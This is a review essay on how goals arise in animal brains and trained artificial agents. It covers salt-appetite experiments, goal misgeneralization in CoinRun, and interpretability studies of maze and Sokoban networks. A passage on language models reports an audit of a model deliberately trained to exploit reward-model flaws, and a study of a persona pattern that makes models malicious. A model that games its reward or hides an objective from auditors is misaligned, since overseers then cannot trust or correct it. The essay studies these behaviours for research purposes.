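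For this reason, Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that the rats used a kind of model-based prediction. The lever brought to mind the taste of salt, not just a memory of something nasty, and the rats' current state made that taste desirable. Ordinary planning would also have failed, because the only value for salt in the rats' memory was negative, so their brains had to compute a new one. The prediction could still be very simple. Dayan and Berridge revive Ivan Pavlov's idea that a cue can activate some of the sensory areas that respond to the outcome it predicts.

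*Reward Bases* explains the result with separate values for each type of reward, weighted by need, and without a model of what follows what. Rats would only need to be born ready to learn how much salt to expect after each cue. If the salt lever has a salt expectation of 1 and the weight on salt changes from −1 to 1, the lever's value also changes from −1 to 1. The other levers have a salt expectation of 0, so their values don't change. This is efficient, and *Reward Bases* notes that fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their bodily needs. But it works only for outcomes on the animal's inborn list.

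The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the salt came directly after the lever, but a longer sequence might. Suppose the lever comes before a tone and the tone before the salt, and the rat then learns, without the lever present, that the tone now leads to water. When the rat becomes salt-deficient, it would not find the lever attractive if it predicts step by step from lever to tone to water. If it has stored an expectation of salt for the lever, it would approach the lever anyway.

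Dopamine signals also depend on the body's state. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt normally lowers the activity of rats' dopamine neurons, but after salt depletion it raises their activity even more than sugar does. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models this dependence by adding drive to a standard learning agent. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that after rats had eaten their fill, a food cue triggered less dopamine release, even before the rats had experienced the cue and the food together again. If dopamine signals an error, the brain must compute at least part of that error from present needs as well as past rewards.

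### From one pleasant taste to a long-range plan

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a broader theory of how inborn needs lead to learned goals. He divides the brain into two subsystems. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge of the world and builds a model of it from experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome largely specifies. It can't interpret the world model, but it can send the learning subsystem rewards and corrections.

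Byrnes illustrates the theory with someone who eats a delicious cake and spends the next two years wanting another slice. At the first bite, signals from the tongue go to both subsystems. The learning subsystem adds them to the person's knowledge of the cake, while the steering subsystem responds with inborn reactions such as salivation and hormone release.

The learning subsystem also contains predictors that learn to predict these reactions. Before the first bite, they predicted only a mild response. The steering subsystem then corrects them, and from then on they predict a strong response whenever the person thinks of eating that cake, so an inborn reaction to a taste is now linked to a learned concept.

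The same predictors then evaluate plans. Suppose an idle thought about the cake produces a prediction of 0.1, a vague idea of getting some produces 0.3, and a realistic plan to order one produces 0.8. Byrnes thinks the brain treats each increase as a positive prediction error and keeps the new thought, and treats a decrease as a negative error and drops the new thought. The person therefore gradually moves towards workable plans, even though the steering subsystem has no concept of a bakery. If the person feels sick, the steering subsystem gives less reward for the same prediction of eating, and the plan loses its appeal.

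This theory fits the salt experiment well. A predictor would have learned that the salt lever comes before a salty taste, and the steering subsystem would have combined that prediction with the body's new need. But the other explanations fit too, and Byrnes says he has no rigorous model of the planning stage. Daydreaming is a difficulty for the theory because vividly imagining the cake might produce a stronger prediction than a dull plan to order it, in which case the person would sit and imagine cake. Byrnes answers that the predictions roughly follow how likely the person thinks they are to eat the cake. The predictors would then have to distinguish imagining from expecting, and the theory does not yet explain how they learn to.

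### What the genome can specify

Alex Turner, who argued that training does not generally make reward an agent's goal, has also argued that the genome can't directly specify goals that involve learned concepts. People fear death, for example, but a newborn has no concept of death. The concept forms later, in a pattern of connections that depends on the person's experience. Because the location of that pattern isn't fixed in advance, the genome can't wire fear to it. Turner compares the problem to finding the concept of a tree inside a trained neural network, which researchers find hard even when they can inspect every connection.

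If Turner is right, evolution could not have given people most of their goals directly. This would rule out a simple version of Byrnes's theory, in which the steering subsystem recognises good plans by looking for certain concepts, but not the version Byrnes proposes. The genome can specify a circuit that responds to salt on the tongue, because the nerves from the tongue reach the brainstem by a predictable route. A learned predictor then finds the activity that tends to come before that taste, wherever in the brain it occurs.

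Turner's argument is about what is difficult for evolution, and it isn't a proof. The area of cortex that responds most to faces is in roughly the same place in most people, so some learned knowledge does have a predictable location. But the location of a whole area is much less specific than that of a single concept. Evolution can also use crude detectors to guide learning. Newly hatched chicks prefer objects with something like a hen's head and neck, which helps them learn about their own mother.

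Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but the goals it produces in animals are different. A rat has mechanisms that make salt attractive when its body needs some. These mechanisms helped its ancestors survive, but the rat has no concept of genes or descendants.

### Goals that create rewards

Rewards shape goals, but in people a goal can also determine what counts as a reward. In 2022, Samuel McDougle and colleagues asked people to learn which choices led to good outcomes. A good outcome earned points in one condition; in the other, it was an unfamiliar abstract image that the researchers had just told them to treat as the goal. People learned from the images too, although the images had never been paired with anything pleasant. Brain scans showed reward-like responses to the images in dopamine-related regions, and the results suggested that the prefrontal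 cortex helped produce those responses.

Most experiments ask people to choose the best option, so the most rewarding option is also the one that fits the goal. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value*, separated the two by sometimes asking people to choose the worst option instead. People's choices and brain activity depended more on how well an option fitted the current goal than on how rewarding it was. Some brain activity did follow expected reward separately from goal fit.

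Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people treat such goals as learned setpoints, much like the body's setpoints for water or warmth. For example, taxi drivers often go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days. In one of their experiments, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. People tended to choose the scarcer animal, and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected how much each choice corrected the imbalance. The choices alone are weak evidence for setpoints, because the payment rule gave anyone who wanted money a reason to choose the scarcer animal. The brain activity is more suggestive, since it did not depend on the total number of animals.

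McDougle's experiment gives the clearest evidence that an arbitrary goal can produce its own reward, but the participants got the goal from a researcher. They presumably adopted it for reasons such as wanting to do well or to be helpful. Those motives must also come from somewhere, and researchers understand the inborn basis of social motives much less well than that of hunger or the need for salt.

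## Do trained artificial agents represent goals without being built to?

An animal's goals begin with inborn needs, whereas an artificial agent usually starts with random connections and a reward its designer defined. Some networks trained only to earn this reward develop internal signals for places they might go or moves they are about to make, even though nobody gave them a separate place to store a goal. Researchers have read these signals and changed them to send agents to different places or along different routes. The evidence is stronger for plans than for goals, because a signal for a target's location may only be part of what the agent perceives rather than a goal.

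### Running past the coin

In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated it with CoinRun, a video game where the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, even though the reward had been correct throughout.

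Counting coins can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. An agent trained to find cheese near the top-right corner of a maze needed more variety, and kept using the corner as a guide until the region where cheese could appear was quite large.

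Another of these experiments resembles Rajcic and Søgaard's example of an imaginary mouse that was really searching for something yellow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

To separate a misdirected agent from an incompetent one, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path $\tau$. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule with no such aim. If both explanations start out equally likely, then

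$$P(\text{goal-directed} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) + p_{\text{device}}(\tau)}$$

where $p_{\text{agent}}$ and $p_{\text{device}}$ are the probabilities of the path under each explanation. In a small grid, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location scored 0.9999, while the path of an agent that got stuck scored 0.07. The definition uses only the path, so it can't show whether the agent has an internal goal signal or just a learned tendency to go right.

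Looking inside the CoinRun agent could also have been misleading. Its network has two outputs, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates value and is used to train the actor. The critic gave its highest values near the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no detectable difference. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Someone who looked only at the critic's values could have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall, when it was actually trying to move to the right.

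### Moving the cheese inside a network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a representation of a goal inside one of the cheese-seeking networks. During training, the cheese had always been in a five-by-five region at the top right of the maze.

The agent reached the cheese in 71% of about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Three distances predicted its choice with 82% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. An agent that can't walk through walls has little reason to use straight-line distance, so the sight of nearby cheese seems to attract it.

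A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of units. Each unit corresponds to a region of the maze. The researchers inspected the channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11 channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

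Changing a single unit out of 32,768 was often enough to redirect the agent. The researchers set one unit in one channel to a high value, and the agent often headed for the corresponding place. To measure how well this worked, they took the shortest path to the chosen place and calculated the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of making each correct move:

$$P = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_t)^{1/t}$$

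In 13 × 13 mazes, $P$, a per-step score, averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If the target is ten steps away, the agent has a $0.647^{10}$ = 1.3% chance of walking there without a wrong move in the first case and a 2.6% chance in the second. These percentages understate its success because it can still arrive after a detour.

Both edits worked less well than putting real cheese in the chosen place, which suggests that the network tracks cheese in other ways that the researchers did not find. The edits also worked less well for places far from the agent's usual route to the top-right corner.

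Researchers can read the 11 channels and change them to redirect the agent roughly as predicted. But the channels may represent where the cheese is rather than that the agent is pursuing it. The researchers also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, often as if the cheese had been hidden, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to go there. The agent also sometimes ignored the edited location, as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so some other part of the network must help determine whether it goes there.

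A better test of distinctness would compare mazes with the cheese in the same place, some where the agent heads for the cheese and others where it heads for the corner. A signal that differed between the two groups would be closer to representing a goal.

### A plan for pushing boxes

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that learned the game by model-free training. Like the network in Wang's two-step experiment, it had no built-in model of what its actions would do.

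For each square of the grid, the researchers trained simple linear decoders to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These decoders received only the network's 32 activity values for that square. They did far better than decoders given the game board instead. The comparison was needed because the decoders could have computed the solution themselves rather than read it from the network's activity.

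Together, the decoded moves formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes abandoned a blocked route or assigned a box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded routes became more accurate, as expected if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

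They then tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Left alone, it took the short one. For each option, such as "pushed left" or "never", a decoder has a list of weights $w$. The researchers added these weights to the network's activity $g$ at the relevant squares:

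$$g_{\text{new}} = g + w$$

They added the weights for "never" along the short route and those for the right direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: decoder weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: decoder weights | Box's route: random weights |
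|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, but edits based on the decoder's weights did much better in every layer. This is strong evidence that the network uses the plan. The edits changed how the agent solved the level, but not its goal.

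*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains in more detail how a closely related network plans. Of its 96 channels, 59 represent routes. In a typical route channel, activity at a square means that a box there will be pushed in a particular direction. Connections between these channels extend each route one square at a time. An obstacle produces negative activity, which spreads back along the route and erases it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker, much as in the model of how flies and fish choose between targets.

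When the researchers erased the activity that the 59 route channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and that the route channels act somewhat like a value function. But their analysis shows that a preference can affect behaviour without a separate signal representing it. The agent lost a little reward for each step in training and learned to prefer short routes, yet the activity in the route channels doesn't represent a route's length. The network usually chooses a short route because that route connects the box to the target sooner, and the researchers were able to use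 this to make the agent take a longer one.

The same may be true of the goal itself. Eight other channels mainly represent the locations of targets, boxes and the agent. Every level has the same aim, to get the boxes onto the targets, so the network never needs a signal to distinguish this aim from another, and the aim can remain implicit in its connections. Basu's rats, by contrast, had to remember which of ten wells to run to next.

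### Information an agent doesn't use

In an artificial network, as in a brain, a decoder can find information that has no effect on behaviour. The CoinRun agent receives an image of the scene around it, so a decoder could probably find a visible coin's location in its network even though the agent runs past the coin. If the agent doesn't use this signal, changing it to indicate a different location should leave the agent's path unchanged.

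A decoder can also rely on signals that don't affect the agent's behavior. Suppose that channels A and B both become active when an agent is about to turn left, but only A influences its moves. Both channels predict the turn equally well in the recordings, so the decoder may weight them equally. An edit of size 1 along the decoder's weights then adds 0.71 to each channel. If A has to rise by 0.9 to make the agent turn, this edit fails, but adding 1 to A alone works. A decoder that relied entirely on B would predict every turn, even though editing B would not change the agent's moves.

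Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the Sokoban network take a different action by editing either the channels they had identified or the combination of channels a decoder had found. For the agent's own route, editing the identified channels worked 53.2% of the time, and editing the decoder's combination worked 20.7% of the time. For box routes, the rates were closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%. They attribute the decoders' lower scores to channels that correlate with the plan but don't produce it.

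A successful edit does not by itself identify a goal either. The most effective edits in the Sokoban network, at 99.7%, were to channels that represent the next move. These channels are so close to the network's output that changing them is much like setting the move directly. Edits can also work by making the agent misperceive its surroundings, as may have happened in the maze, or by creating activity that never occurs naturally. Copying activity from another maze, as Mini and colleagues did, reduces this last risk because each channel at least receives activity that the network produces naturally.

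### Planning ahead in a larger world

Mazes and Sokoban levels are small, and the agent can see everything. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, where an agent sees only a small part of a 96 × 96 grid. The agent must find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and it gets more reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half.

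The trained agents had recurrent networks but no built-in world model. They first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to places where they had found food. They tended to return to patches where they had seen more cows, met fewer predators and eaten less often. A linear decoder applied to a network's activity could predict, with better than chance accuracy, where the agent would be relative to its starting point 50 to 100 steps later.

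This is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban experiments provide, because an agent's future position can be partly predicted from its present one. An agent that is far east of its starting point and often returns there will probably be further west in 100 steps, whether or not it has planned the journey. To show that the activity represents a destination, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the agent went somewhere else.

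The researchers trained the agents to predict their own position as well as to earn reward, and the position signal depended on this extra task. Without it, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large worlds. ForageWorld would still be a good place to test flexibility, because the agents get hungry and thirsty. Researchers could fill an agent's food reserve while it is walking to a patch and see whether a signal for that patch disappears.

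Agents that perform a task equally well can still represent it differently. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two networks with almost identical structures to solve the same maze. The network that learned the values of actions represented positions similarly if they played the same role in the maze. The other, which adjusted its policy directly, represented positions similarly if they required the same move. A method for interpreting one network might therefore fail on the other, as Rajcic and Søgaard feared.

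### Goals in language models

A language model can get a goal from its prompt, the text it receives before it responds, or from its training. Anyone can read a goal in a prompt, such as "book the cheapest flight", and changing the words usually changes what the model does. A goal acquired in training is part of the model's connections, so it can persist across prompts and may conflict with them.

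Researchers can separate the effects of the prompt from those of training by giving one model different prompts, and by giving the same prompt to models with different training. A signal that changes with the instruction may represent the goal in the prompt, or only the words. For example, finding "flight" in a model's activity doesn't show that the model is trying to book a flight. Halvagal and colleagues report that language models organised their activity in either of the two ways the team found in the maze networks, depending on how the prompt described a navigation task.

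Arghal and colleagues compared a language model's behaviour with its internal activity as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. From this activity they decoded a rough map that included the positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Such comparisons can help explain mistakes. An agent that moves away from the goal but towards where its internal map puts the goal probably has the right goal but an inaccurate map. But the goal's location was part of the task given to the model, so decoding it does not reveal a goal that came from training.

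Researchers use hidden-objective audits to look for goals of that kind. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic deliberately gave a language model such a goal. They trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it went on to exploit others that it had seen only in the documents. This suggests that the model had a general objective, which Bennett would require of a goal, rather than a collection of separate habits.

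Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and a technique that splits the network's activity into more interpretable patterns. The fourth team could talk to the model but had no access to its internal activity or training data, and did not find the objective. Access clearly helped, but the successful teams could combine several methods, so the result doesn't show that internal activity alone would have been enough. The invented documents also described the flaws explicitly, which may have made the objective easier to find than one that developed by accident. A pattern in the network's activity related to flaws in reward models might also represent the model's knowledge of them rather than an intention to exploit them.

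Another experiment from 2025 comes closer to the causal test. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that gave malicious answers on many subjects after training on narrow data such as insecure computer code. They found a pattern of activity associated with villainous characters. Strengthening it made a model's answers more malicious, and weakening it made them less so. The pattern therefore affects a disposition that the model acquired in training. But it doesn't specify any outcome for the model to bring about, so it is more like a character trait than a goal.

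## How can a goal system modelled on the brain be built into an agent's architecture?

Researchers had to search trained networks for goals because those networks had no dedicated place to store one, but a designer can build one in. The simplest way is to give the policy an extra input that specifies the goal. More elaborate designs add a part that sets subgoals, a ring of units that picks a direction, or a set of modules modelled on brain areas. Some of these designs copy a biological circuit, while others came from computer science and researchers only later noticed their resemblance to brains. A brain-like part can help an agent for reasons unrelated to biology, such as extra memory, so a higher score alone doesn't show that copying the brain was useful.

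### The goal as an input

A *goal-conditioned policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$. The matching value function, $V(s, g)$, gives the total future reward the agent can expect from $s$ if reward comes only from reaching $g$. Leslie Kaelbling studied such agents in 1993, and in 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues trained neural networks that could each estimate values for many goals. *Improvements on Hindsight Learning* (2018) notes that such networks can generalise to combinations of state and goal they were not trained on.

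Suppose an agent moves one square at a time on a five-by-five grid without walls and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, so a square $d$ steps from the goal has a value of $0.9^{d-1}$. The agent has practised with goals all over the grid and now stands in the centre. The table gives the value of the square each step leads to, for two goals.

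| Step | Goal at the middle of the east edge | Goal at the middle of the south edge |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| East | 1 | 0.81 |
| South | 0.81 | 1 |
| West | 0.81 | 0.81 |

With the first goal as its input, the agent steps east. If someone changes $g$ to the second goal, the same network gives the highest value to the step south, and the agent turns at once. It needs no retraining because it has already learned routes to both places. The model-free rat in the first section stored values for only one goal and would have had to learn the new route from scratch.

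The goal $g$ is an input to the network, and whoever runs the agent sets it. They can easily read the agent's goal from $g$ and change the goal by changing $g$, provided that the network relies on it.

Learning about many goals takes a lot of experience, and an agent that rarely reaches its goal gets little reward to learn from. In 2017 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI introduced *hindsight experience replay*, which relabels failures as successes for other goals. Suppose the agent leaves the centre for the east edge but moves north twice and then west, ending on the north edge with no reward. The algorithm stores the walk, replaces the goal with the square where the agent ended up, and recalculates the rewards, so that the last move now brings a reward of 1. As the agent replays the walk, value spreads back from that move to the earlier ones, as it did in the rat's maze, and the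 agent learns a route to the north edge.

The substitution works because the goal does not affect what a move does, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains. A step west leads to the same square whatever the agent was trying to reach. The method needs a rule for calculating the reward under any goal and a learning algorithm that can use moves chosen by a different policy.

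Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabelling on a puzzle in which an agent flips switches one at a time to match a target pattern. A standard network solved puzzles with up to 13 switches, and the same network with relabelling solved them with 50. On simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pushing a box to a target, the learning algorithm failed without relabelling and succeeded with it. According to *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021), the method also creates a kind of curriculum, because the relabelled goals are easy at first and get closer to the intended ones as the agent improves. But the agent still has to reach distant places by chance before it can learn about them. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) notes that this becomes exponentially less likely with distance.

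These gains come from how the agent uses its data. Neither the goal input nor relabelling copies a brain circuit, but the goal input resembles the prefrontal signal in Miller and Cohen's theory, which represents a rule and changes how other pathways respond. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) suggests another parallel, that people hold their goals in working memory while they learn. If so, people should learn more slowly when they have more goals to remember. A network doesn't have this memory limit because it receives its goal again at every step.

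### One level sets goals for another

In a hierarchical agent, a higher level chooses a subgoal and a lower level tries to reach it. The lower level is a goal-conditioned policy, but its goal comes from inside the agent.

Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton named their 1993 version *feudal* reinforcement learning after lords and vassals, not after anything in the brain. A manager might send its worker to a door and reward it for getting there, even if the door turns out to be the wrong one. The worker can therefore learn to reach doors before the manager has learned which door leads to food. In FeUdal Networks, introduced by Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues at DeepMind in 2017, the manager sets a direction in a learned space of states. That direction is a little like the fly's goal direction, though the idea did not come from flies.

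The comparison with brains came later, in 2009, when Matthew Botvinick, Yael Niv and Andrew Barto proposed that the prefrontal cortex supports something like hierarchical reinforcement learning. José Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues tested a consequence of this in 2011 with a game in which people drove a truck to collect a package and deliver it to a house. Sometimes the package jumped to a new place, which changed its distance from the truck but not the length of the whole trip. Such a jump should cause a prediction error only in an agent that treats the package as a subgoal, because the final reward is as far away as before. Activity in people's anterior cingulate cortex responded to these jumps, which suggests that the brain evaluates progress towards subgoals separately.

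Hierarchies often help artificial agents, possibly more by improving exploration than by dividing a task into sensible parts. In 2019 Ofir Nachum and colleagues compared explanations for the benefit in simulated walking, navigation and object-moving tasks, and attributed most of it to exploration. An agent that heads for one subgoal for many steps covers more ground than one that chooses randomly at every step. Simpler exploration methods that copied this persistence performed about as well as the full hierarchies.

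### Reducing a distant goal to a nearer one

A manager usually needs reward to learn which subgoals are useful. In *Goal Reduction with Loop-Removal Accelerates RL and Models Human Brain Activity*, Cheng and Brown (2024) trained a network to propose subgoals without using reward or stored values. Their *goal-reducer* takes the current state and the goal and produces a state somewhere between them. It can then take that state as the new goal and produce a nearer one.

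The network learns from the agent's random walks, which contain many detours. Suppose a corridor runs from A through B and E to F, a dead end leads from B to C and D, and the agent walks A, B, C, D, C, B, E, F. The loop-removal step copies this walk into a list, one place at a time. Whenever it reaches a place already on the list, it deletes everything from the earlier visit onwards and adds the place again. The list ends up as A, B, E, F, and the network learns subgoals from this shorter path.

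Cheng and Brown use two measures of a subgoal's quality. If $d(x, y)$ is the shortest distance from $x$ to $y$, then for a subgoal $m$ between state $s$ and goal $g$

$$\text{Optimality} = \frac{d(s,g)}{d(s,m) + d(m,g)}$$

$$\text{Equidex} = \frac{d(m,g) - d(s,m)}{d(s,m) + d(m,g)}$$

An optimality of 1 means that the subgoal requires no detour, and an equidex of 0 means that it is halfway. For the trip from A to F:

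| Subgoal | Optimality | Equidex |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.33 |
| E | 1 | −0.33 |
| D | 0.43 | 0.14 |

D is closest to halfway, but going through it more than doubles the distance. An agent that picked subgoals from the original walk could choose D. Removing the loops prevents this, because only B and E remain between the two ends.

In a randomly connected graph and a maze of four rooms, subgoals learned with loop removal had higher optimality than those learned from unedited walks, and both were much better than randomly chosen states. The researchers then added the goal-reducer to standard learning algorithms. When an agent was less certain what to do about a distant goal than about the proposed subgoal, training shifted its choices for the goal towards those for the subgoal. Agents with the goal-reducer learned faster in the maze and in a task where a seven-jointed robot arm had to reach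 a point in space. The agents without it also used hindsight replay, so relabelling can't explain the difference. These comparisons test the goal-reducer as a whole, so the direct evidence for loop removal comes from the measures of subgoal optimality.

Another version did not use learned values. It combined the goal-reducer with a local policy that could only reach neighbouring squares. If the local policy's choice of action was uncertain, the agent reduced the goal, up to three times, until the local policy could act on it. In a 19 × 19 maze, this version did better than standard learning with or without a goal-reducer. But it also had an extra network that learned to predict the next image, which may have contributed.

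Cheng and Brown compared their agent with people by reusing brain scans of 24 people from the earlier study *Foundations of human spatial problem solving*. Participants had to collect a key and then open a chest, and the locations of both changed between rounds. The researchers measured how similar brain activity was between each pair of 64 situations, which were combinations of position, task and phase, and did the same for each part of the agent. Patterns of similarity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex matched those in the agent's goal representation and goal-reducer. Patterns in the putamen, part of the striatum, matched those in the agent's representation of the current state.

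This is weak evidence that people reduce goals in the same way. The cluster of brain activity that matched the agent's goal representation covered more than 16,000 small volumes of the scan, with peaks in the putamen on both sides, so the match was not confined to the prefrontal cortex. Any agent that solves the task also has to distinguish the same keys, chests and positions, so it might show similar patterns. Evidence that animals and people use subgoals inspired the design, but Cheng and Brown acknowledge that loop removal, the part that seems to improve the subgoals, has no clear biological counterpart. The agent sets only the subgoals, and the final goal still comes from outside. In the maze task, it is given as a picture of the target location.

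### Ring attractors that choose actions

Ring attractors are a clearer case of borrowing from the brain. In *Spatial-Aware Decision-Making with Ring Attractors in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Saura, Allmendinger and colleagues (2024) used the circuit that tracks a fly's heading to choose an agent's actions. The ring places similar actions, such as "left" and "up-left", next to each other, so activating one also helps activate the other, whereas ordinary networks treat these two actions as no more alike than "left" and "right".

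Each action $a$ has an angle $\phi_a$ on the ring and a learned value $Q(s,a)$. The input to a unit at angle $\phi$ is

$$x(\phi) = \sum_a c_a\,Q(s,a)\,e^{-(\phi - \phi_a)^2/2w_a^2}$$

where $w_a$ determines how widely the value spreads and $c_a = 1/\sqrt{2\pi w_a}$ is a scaling factor. Units excite their neighbours, and one inhibitory unit in the middle suppresses them all. After 50 updates, the most active unit determines the action.

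Suppose there are eight directions, 45 degrees apart, and $w_a$ is 30 degrees for all of them. Each direction's input then includes about 0.325 of each neighbour's value. West has a value of 1 and its two neighbours have 0, while east has 0.9 and its neighbours have 0.8 each. The scaling factor is the same for every action here, so it can be left out. West's input is then 1 and east's is 0.9 + 0.325 × 1.6 = 1.42. An ordinary agent would go west, but the ring favours east. Favouring east is sensible if the values are noisy estimates, because the neighbours provide extra evidence, but it is a mistake if west is a narrow gap and the only good way out.

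Saura and colleagues first attached this ring to an existing agent, which learned faster in the game Super Mario Bros and in a driving simulation. The agent did even better when each $w_a$ reflected uncertainty about the action's value. But the ring added nearly 300% to the computing time, so they built a faster version as the last layer of a recurrent network, with connections that start out weaker between units further apart on the ring. They used two rings for games that combine movement with other actions, such as firing.

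They tested this version on the Atari 100k benchmark, in which an agent learns each game from only 100,000 steps. They used the 19 games whose actions fit on one or two rings, and added the ring to an agent called EfficientZero. A score of 1 means human-level play:

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero, as originally reported | 1.101 | 0.420 |
| EfficientZero, rerun by Saura and colleagues | 0.959 | 0.403 |
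| EfficientZero with a ring | 1.454 | 0.531 |

The headline improvement of 53% is relative to the rerun. Relative to the originally reported scores, the mean rises by 32% and the median by 26%. The choice of baseline matters most in individual games, such as Asterix, where the agent with the ring scores more than twice as high as the rerun but only 21% higher than the reported score. The agent with the ring still beats the rerun in all 19 games and the reported scores in 18.

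Saura and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove or scramble one feature, to test whether the ring's arrangement mattered. In Super Mario Bros, they placed the actions around the ring at random, so that opposite moves might be neighbours. In two Atari games, Ms Pacman and Chopper Command, they kept the recurrent network but removed the circular pattern of connections. Performance in the Atari games fell sharply, and they report that the agent then did worse than the baseline. So the gain doesn't come merely from adding a recurrent layer.

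It may not require a ring attractor either. The input already blends the values of neighbouring actions before the recurrent connections act, and those connections moved well away from their original ring pattern during training. Testing an agent with the blending but no recurrence would show how much the attractor contributes.

This ring also lacks an explicit goal. In a fly, the ring holds the heading, FC2 cells supply the goal direction, and PFL3 cells compare the two. The artificial ring holds the values of possible moves, and the goal is implicit in how the agent learned those values. *Online Preplay and Offline Replay Optimize Action Selection in a Closed-Loop Navigation* (2026) likewise uses a ring of 40 units for movement directions, but its agent moves in an average of the active units' preferred directions.

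### More of the insect brain

*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (Staples, 2026) combines several insect-like parts in one agent. One module tracks heading, and its connections initially form a ring. Another imitates the mushroom body, an insect memory centre, by allowing only 32 of its 512 units to be active at once. Four small controllers propose actions for stabilising, avoiding, approaching and exploring, and an arbiter learns how much weight to give each proposal.

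The agent had to reach food while avoiding obstacles and a predator. Over six training runs, its average return was −2,799, compared with −3,778 for a recurrent network and −4,728 for a network without memory. All three had similar numbers of adjustable connections. But results varied so much between runs that the lead over the recurrent network is only about twice its standard error. None of the agents learned the task well. Food was worth 10, and a return of −2,799 is roughly what an agent would get by spending 100 steps close to the predator. Staples did not remove the modules one at a time, so the insect-like features may have helped no more than any other division into modules would. The agent also has no separate goal store. The direction of the food is one of its observations, and the arbiter's weights determine whether it approaches.

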